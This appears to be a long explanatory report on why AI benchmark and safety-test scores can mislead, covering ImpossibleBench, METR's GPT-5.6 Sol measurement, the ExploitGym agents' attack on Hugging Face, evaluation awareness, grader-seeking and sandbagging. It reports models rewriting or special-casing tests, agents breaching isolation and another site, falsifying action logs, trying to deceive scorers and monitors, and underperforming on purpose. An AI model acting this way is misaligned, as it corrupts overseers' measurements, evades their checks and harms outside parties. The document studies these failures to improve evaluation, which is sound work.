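That 63% amounts to about 55 of the model's 87 points, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. If the other successes were unaffected, the model could still solve roughly three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. How often a model copies is therefore a poor measure of how much its score is inflated, and the 14-point drop is a much better one. Some of the drop could come from losing access to ordinary documentation, but probably not much, because the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under the same restrictions.

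The effect on apparent progress was larger. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the usual set-up but by only 6 in the sealed one, with both models at their highest setting. More than half of the newer model's lead came from access to the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 1 to 4 points on this benchmark.

Cursor sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in the result. But it reports that its own Composer 2.5 had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the study more credible. The gaps also depend on the instructions, because models tried to cheat more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a fix by SWE-bench's maintainers that removes later project history.

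A programmer who finds and uses an existing fix for a bug has done nothing wrong, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. A model's score on such a test becomes misleading when a developer presents it as evidence that the model can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

### ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues designed a test that a model can pass only by cheating. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and had an AI model alter the checks to contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong, so a check might require 5 when the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the checks require both 4 and 5.

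The models could read and edit the checks, but the researchers instructed them to follow the task description, leave the checks alone, and stop and explain if a check was wrong. A model that followed these instructions should therefore score 0%. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also confirmed that neither the original human fix nor an empty submission would pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The Claude models mostly rewrote the checks. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including code that detected a particular check and returned the answer needed to pass it.

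Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a program before it can find a shortcut.

Some passes may not be deliberate cheating, because a model that sees a single odd expected value might conclude that the user wants it. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 justified its code as preserving backward compatibility, and the researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. Misunderstanding is a much less plausible explanation for the conflicting version, where the checks contradict each other. The rates are also weak evidence about ordinary tests, in which most tasks have an honest solution. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic helped fund the study and employs one of its authors.

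### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

On a normal benchmark, an evaluator who discovers cheating has to decide how to count it. METR faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR estimates the time horizon from how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

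METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
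| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | – |

The figures differ so much because the cheating affected long tasks, which largely determine where the success rate reaches 50%. If the cheats count as successes, the model seems to succeed at nearly every length METR can test, so the estimate is far beyond the longest task. METR doesn't consider its tasks reliable at that range.

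Discarding the cheating attempts was not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the estimate.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the Cursor results suggest is often wrong. The 11.3-hour figure isn't a safe minimum either, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. It does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

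The choice affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against other models. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR, the outside evaluator, still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own test had failed, METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

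### The attack on Hugging Face

Attempts to cheat on a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give a way in. These tasks unintentionally resemble those in ImpossibleBench, which are impossible by design.

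METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours.

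As far as METR could tell, that cheat would have worked, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions. They spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that OpenAI had never switched on. As part of that effort, they searched for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

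An early report in The Decoder cited OpenAI's statement that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but METR found that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. METR did not check these labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate. Almost all the agents showed some interest in the scorer, and 89 also showed some in solutions or records. Still, METR's interpretation fits the agents' behaviour, since many were already confident that their task had no solution.

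Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### What the remedies cost

Isolation prevents cheating, so the evaluator doesn't have to judge motives afterwards, but it can make the test less realistic. When Zhong and colleagues hid the checks from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the checks restored their performance and stopped them from rewriting the checks, but they could still write code that recognised them.

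Complete isolation is also hard to achieve. Cursor's sealed set-up still allows package downloads because many coding tasks need them. The OpenAI agents found each other through the internal service that supplied their packages.

Changing the instructions takes less work and can reduce cheating, though the effect varies by model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the models already had strict instructions, an option to stop and call for a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

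Strict instructions may also discourage good habits, such as writing new tests. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Datacurve in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of runs on the DeepSWE benchmark, but in only 28% and 18% of runs, respectively, on SWE-bench Pro, whose instructions forbid changes to tests. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the instructions may not fully explain the gap. A low rate of cheating under careful instructions also doesn't show how a model behaves when a customer's instructions are careless.

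Reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did and wrote, can reveal cheating that nobody anticipated. There are usually too many for people to read, so evaluators use AI models to check them. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, these monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. If a model passes 20% of a benchmark's tasks by cheating and the monitor catches 60% of those cases, the score is still inflated by 8 percentage points.

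In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and it found that the model often made errors in its analysis. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

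Counting detected cheating as failure takes little effort and removes the points a model would have gained from it. This is a sensible rule for a coding benchmark, but in a test for a dangerous ability it can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it without cheating. An evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did, but this takes time, and the model may find another loophole. When there is no time for that, the evaluator can publish the estimate under each way of counting, as METR did, so that readers can at least see how much the choice affects the result.

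A developer could also use a monitor's findings to train the cheating out of a model. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, since that would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR found the visible cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR writes that it might worry more if a later model showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

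## How safety tests lose their value as evidence

METR's worry about a model that learns to evade detection applies to any safety test that also guides training. Developers run safety tests to tell safe models from unsafe ones. If training teaches unsafe models to pass too, a pass is no longer much evidence of safety.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that someone should have in a model's safety after it passes:

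P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(pass | unsafe) is the chance that an unsafe model passes.

Suppose half of 200 models are safe, but nobody knows which. If 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones pass a test, 95 safe and 20 unsafe models pass. The probability that a passing model is safe is then 95/115, or about 83%, up from 50% before the test. If training raises the unsafe models' pass rate to 90%, 95 safe and 90 unsafe models pass, and the probability falls to 95/185, or about 51%.

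Failing the test also becomes weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. Before the training, only 5 of the 85 models that failed were safe (6%). Afterwards, 5 of the 15 that failed were safe (33%).

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing how often an unsafe model would get the same score. Developers seldom know this, because measuring it requires models they know are unsafe. Researchers can get a rough estimate by training models to misbehave and checking whether the test detects them.

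### How unsafe models come to pass

A safety test loses its value most directly when developers train a model on the test's scenarios. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It would have passed any test with the coin in the usual place. Similarly, a language model can learn to refuse dangerous requests that resemble those in the test but still help with other dangerous requests.

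A developer can also raise the pass rate without training on the test, by choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. If each of ten checkpoints of an unsafe model had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Checkpoints from one training run behave alike, so the real increase would be smaller.

Repeated fixing reduces a test's value as evidence more slowly. Each round removes faults that the test can detect, so the faults that survive many rounds are mostly ones it misses. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) see a similar danger after release. Developers turn the misbehaviour they catch into new tests and train against it, which may favour models that misbehave only when they correctly judge that nobody is monitoring them.

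### The case for fixing what tests find

Safety tests are meant to help developers fix failures. A developer that left known faults in a model to preserve a test's value as evidence would release a worse model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI reasonably paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

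Training a model to fix the faults a test finds can make it safer, but passing that test then becomes weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that training makes 50 of the 100 unsafe models safe and teaches the other 50 to pass 90% of the time. Now 150 of the 200 models are safe, up from 100, but a pass raises the probability that a model is safe only from 75% to 76%. The overall pass rate also reveals little about whether the training worked. About 94% of the models pass, and 92.5% would have passed if the training had made none of them safe and had only taught all 100 unsafe models to pass 90% of the time. A pass on a fresh test with the original pass rates would raise the probability from 75% to 93%. The developer should therefore fix the faults and then use a different test to judge the result.

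OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If it uses those tests to guide the new training, a pass by the next model will be weaker evidence of alignment than Astra's failure was of misalignment.

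### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can raise an unsafe model's chance of passing even if the developer has never trained on the test. The main early evidence comes from a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3 by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The released model sometimes wrote things like "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and this awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

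The researchers then looked at the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, which came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, even though the training included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero in ability tests, so the model had not started making such remarks everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya have since studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. A metagaming model need not conclude that it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the grader rewards. In one scenario, the instructions forbade the model to use code for its calculations, and it reasoned that someone might inspect its tool calls. Metagaming increased over the course of training in both ability tests and alignment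 tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one scenario metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

They also compared a late checkpoint from this training with the released o3, which had been through alignment training. The table shows the percentage of samples with metagaming and with misbehaviour in three scenarios. In the first, the model has to record readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. In the second, it learns that a high quiz score will have unwelcome consequences for it, such as blocking its deployment. In the third, it gets an impossible coding task and may falsely claim to have finished.

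| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |
| Underperforming on a quiz | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1 | 58.3 | – | – |

The logs scenario has the best result but is the hardest to interpret, because the model may have become honest or may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which.

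Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The decline is good news only if the newer model also notices tests less often, and counting its remarks can't show whether it does.

Metagaming doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In many of the alignment scenarios, o3 misbehaved as often or more often when its metagaming increased, so metagaming was not inflating those results at the time. It was also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures come from different models and a different counting method than the test figures, but the gap is so large that the test scenarios probably look quite unlike normal work to a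 model.

### Siding with the grader

A model can also act on what it thinks a grader wants without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured behaviour instead of counting such mentions. They wrote realistic articles, papers and textbook passages that presented an invented claim as true, and trained a model on them until it believed the claim. Stating the claim in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might not believe it.

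They trained two copies of each model. The documents for the first copy stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share of comprehensions in copy 2

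If the copies used comprehensions in 80% and 30% of cases, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Making the grader and the leadership disagree matters because a model that is told only about the grader's preference might assume that everybody likes comprehensions.

The grader gap grew during o3's ability training. In comparisons without a grader, such as between users and the leadership, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders reward had much more influence on whether it kept the promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

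To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that the research group Redwood Research had trained to exploit scoring rules. One had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less in the other model, which was a weaker exploiter. The researchers also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to please.

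The o3 results show how the pass rate in the Bayes example could rise to 90%. A model that does whatever it thinks the grader rewards will pass any test in which it guesses correctly, regardless of how it would behave without a grader. The results come from intermediate checkpoints of a 2025 model, before safety training, so they do not show how strongly a current product follows graders.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In the card for Claude Fable 5, it reports that the model increasingly tracks whether its environment can be exploited for reward, and that this can affect its behavior.

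### Suppressing the awareness

Researchers can test the effect of awareness more directly by intervening inside the model. They look for a pattern of internal activity that occurs when the model recognises a test, weaken that pattern, and run the same safety test again. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, it should now misbehave more.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises an experiment of this kind. The intervention reduced the share of samples in which the model mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, depending on the set-up, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. The wiki is a secondary source, so these figures are only a rough guide. If they are right, the model's perfect score before the intervention had concealed a fault.

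The method can underestimate or overestimate misbehaviour. Some awareness remained, so the true rate could be higher still. But interfering with a model's internal activity may also make it behave erratically for reasons unrelated to tests. Evaluators can check for this by applying an equally strong but random change and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend validating such internal indicators before using them as safety measures.

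### Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities

A model can get a low score on a test of a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability, because the testers failed to bring the ability out, or because it underperformed on purpose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies call for tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

A team can fail to draw out a model's full abilities without acting in bad faith. A team that gets a disappointing coding score will improve the harness and try again, but it has less reason to keep trying after a reassuringly low score on a weapons test. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses an early version of that framework, Mowshowitz wrote that no group of testers can draw out everything that internet users will after release, so a developer should set its thresholds with a margin. The UK's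 AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends repeating tests when a released model gets new tools, a longer context or a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train it further. Any of these could bring out abilities that the original test missed.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) still classed sandbagging by the model as a research topic, an ability that could lead to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for regular tracking. The quiz scenario gives some evidence that it happens. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions, one in which a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment and one in which a score below it would. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly. The released model sandbagged in 10.8% of samples. A model that deliberately missed that share of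 the questions it could answer would score about 71% instead of 80%, which could put it below a cut-off it would otherwise exceed.

Weak elicitation and sandbagging should look different in the data:

| Check | If elicitation is weak | If the model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Give it better tools and more attempts | Score keeps rising | Score may hardly change |
| Change the stated consequences of a high score | Little effect | Score changes |
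| Use harmless tasks of equal difficulty in the same harness | Score is also low | Score is much higher |
| Train it briefly on correct answers | Gradual improvement | Sudden jump |

Suppose the cut-off for a dangerous ability is a score of 50%, and a model scores 20%, 31% and then 40% as testers improve the harness. The last score is below the cut-off, but scores were still rising when the testers stopped, so the result does not support a claim that the model's ability is below the cut-off.

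A multiple-choice score well below chance is another clue that a model is sandbagging. On 200 questions with four options each, random guessing should score about 25%, give or take 6 points. A score of 10% would mean that the model could identify many of the right answers and avoided them. A careful sandbagger could aim for 25% instead, and it might also recognise a harmless comparison task as part of the investigation. Refusals complicate the third check, since a model that openly declines dangerous questions will also do better on harmless ones, but testers can usually see refusals in the transcripts.

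### Keeping tests apart from training

The simplest protection is to keep some tests out of training and to withhold both their questions and their results from the training team, which could otherwise overfit to them. Such a test provides the strongest evidence when the developer runs it rarely, ideally once, on the model it intends to release.

The developer can also split the failures it finds between training and evaluation. If a test turns up 100 scenarios in which the model misbehaves, the training team could receive 50 while the evaluators keep the rest. If misbehaviour disappears only from the first 50, the model has learned those scenarios. Improvement in both halves is better evidence, but it may still be limited to one style of scenario, as it apparently was with the reasoning stories that Spiesberger and colleagues used. The evaluators would also need scenarios written in another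 style.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed rules include keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting thresholds that block further work.

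Hiding a model's reasoning from graders during training avoids pressuring the model to conceal its intentions, but the reasoning can be exposed by accident. A community post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, relays a May 2026 notice in which OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reportedly found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring.

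The thresholds for test recognition carry a similar risk. If the training team responds to a high count of remarks about tests by training the model to make fewer of them, the count will fall whether or not the model still recognises tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn of the same problem with training against either the reasoning or detectors of internal activity. A threshold is useful as long as the team responds to a breach by investigating the cause or building more realistic tests.

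In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes "silent monitoring" during a test. The monitor sends its findings to human evaluators through a separate channel, and they never reach the agent or change its rewards. Lu acknowledges that the findings therefore can't directly correct the agent's behaviour. She also proposes an independent verifier that checks whether the safety controls work, using records that the tested agents cannot alter.

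Companies can also separate the people who evaluate a model from those who develop it, as Scriven advised for school evaluation. OpenAI's early framework assigned a dedicated team to run evaluations and write reports. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside users. A Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. A separate team is more likely to report an unwelcome result, but its members still work for the company that wants to release the model. Separation also does not protect the test if the team passes on every failed scenario for use in training.

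A rival's tests are further removed from a model's training than the developer's own tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Neither company had trained its models with the other's tests in mind. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will now examine from inside OpenAI whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.

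### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic has tried many of these precautions in one experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They could train the model for about 30 minutes per method, and they saw each method's score before proposing the next. Because the agents could revise their fixes repeatedly and quickly, the experiment is a demanding test of whether fixes generalise.

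Each fault had three to five target benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 60 to 90 out of 100 would get 0.75. The agents' goal was to raise the geometric mean of these values, which penalises neglecting any one benchmark. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If a method brought no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score was zero.

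The agents knew the names of the target benchmarks but did not see the test questions. A separate evaluator ran the tests, and an AI monitor read the code for each method and rejected any that used test data. Each fault also had a benchmark that was completely hidden from the agents, and the operating system blocked access to it.

For each fault, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that this made the hidden benchmark part of the selection. They therefore based the final check on Petri, which they had not used to select any of these methods. Petri is an automated audit in which an AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the tested model over several turns.

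For all ten faults, the method with the best target score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, even before that benchmark was used to select methods. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in almost every Petri comparison. When the agents had only one target benchmark, their fixes did not generalise.

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy but allowed only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The best of these beat the original winner on the target benchmarks but did worse under Petri, the final check, where it was barely better than no training at all. A developer that looked only at the target scores would have picked the wrong method.

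The generalisation was also fairly narrow, because each hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the targets. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure, and a fix for it might have no effect on a model that lies when instructed to. The fixes for all ten faults also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. These methods still passed the study's check for lost abilities because it had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

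Some agents tried to cheat, so the researchers flagged and excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hid the nature of a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

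In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the checkpoint scored 65% for alignment under Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This time Sonnet 5 had been optimising the Petri score itself, so the result shows that it could raise that score but not that the improvement would hold outside Petri. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested, which helps as long as they can detect that awareness.

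*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, mainly on tasks where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues worked on faults that already had public benchmarks, and do not claim that their results extend further. For a newly discovered fault, a developer would first have to write one test to guide training and another, different enough from the first, to check the result.

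## Hidden test questions and sealed testing

A second test is a useful check only if the training team hasn't seen it. One way to ensure this is a hidden test, whose organiser keeps the questions secret, runs each model on them and publishes the scores. This prevents contamination as long as the questions stay secret, but keeping them secret is harder when testing an AI model than when testing a student.

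### Where hidden questions leak

The people who write hidden test questions know them, and whoever pays for the work may receive a copy. A company that hosts the test on its computers may also be able to read it. Testing a commercial model exposes the questions to its developer, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the evaluator has to send every question there.

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare hidden benchmark questions with those of the SAT, the American college admission test. The SAT's organiser also keeps its questions confidential, but candidates can't remember enough to pass on much of the test, whereas a developer's server can store an exact copy of a whole benchmark.

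*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of those papers, the researchers may have used the models under terms that let OpenAI use the conversations to improve its products. The survey counted about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks that leaked this way. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the items, but a developer that trains on its users' conversations may include test questions by accident, because they are hard to tell apart from ordinary requests.

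Evaluators normally keep the answers secret, which gives some protection, but a developer could have its staff or a stronger model work them out. Evaluators usually also require the developer to promise by contract not to store the questions, but they have to trust it to keep that promise.

### Public, hidden and renewed tests

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content and its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring answers. The design is the account of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does. They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design, as the SAT's organiser does when it publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades.

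The table compares four kinds of test. HELM is a Stanford University benchmark, AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and SEAL is a set of leaderboards from Scale AI.

| Kind of test | Example | What it protects | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | HELM | Nothing | Every question, answer and score |
| Partly hidden | AILuminate | The official questions, but not their style | The public questions, and whether scores on the two parts differ |
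| Fully hidden | SEAL | The questions and much of their style | The organiser's description and the scores |
| Continually renewed | Chatbot Arena | Against memorised answers, while the questions are new | Past questions and the scoring method |

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the test has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. A developer can use the practice prompts to find real weaknesses, but can also use them to teach a model to behave well on prompts of that style. If the private prompts have the same style, the model will do well on those too, as Olmo 3 did on the half of MuSR it had not trained on.

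Hiding the scoring rule as well may discourage this kind of narrow preparation. Suppose a benchmark combines mathematics and coding. If mathematics openly counts for 80% of the score, a developer that cares about its rank will work mostly on mathematics. If the organiser instead says it will toss a coin to decide which subject counts for 80%, the developer has a reason to work on both. Truong and colleagues cite economic research which found that such a scheme can work better than the best open one when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the organiser does. They also cite a model in which secrecy makes an assessment less accurate, because the assessor doesn't know what those being assessed believe about the rule.

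Renewing the questions means they don't have to stay secret indefinitely, but new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different months aren't comparable unless the organiser retests the older models. In September 2026 Epoch AI started a benchmark that avoids leaked answers by using unsolved problems. *AI in math* describes the set as 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August, so there was no answer key to leak. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours. By the end of October, people or AI models had solved 17 of the problems, and Epoch AI checked that the training data of every model it had evaluated ended before the first solution.

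Few subjects allow testing with unsolved problems, since the organiser must be able to recognise a correct answer that nobody knew beforehand. The benchmark will also become less useful as solutions appear online. A low score is hard to interpret, because some of the problems may be too hard for anyone to solve.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model the following month. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

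Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. When it announced the partnership, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. Epoch AI acknowledged these failures and promised to disclose such terms from the outset in future.

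Because OpenAI had the problems and solutions, it could have trained a model on them. Without training on any of the problems, it could also have written similar ones for practice, or run several checkpoints on FrontierMath and kept the best one. Epoch AI's staff said at the time that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and OpenAI denied that the problems had guided its work on o3 at all. No public evidence shows that this denial was false, but outsiders had no way to confirm it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI's report but that "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

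Epoch AI was still preparing those 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions protects against memorised answers, but OpenAI could still practise on similar problems or solve the 50 itself. The set is also small. If a model scored around 50% on the other 250 problems, its score on the held-out 50 could be about 15 points higher or lower by chance alone, so the comparison would reveal only large inflation.

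Later results give a little more evidence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was leading on FrontierMath, so any benefit OpenAI had from its access was not enough to keep its models in first place. The access could still have given OpenAI a smaller benefit, since Fable 5 may simply have been better at mathematics.

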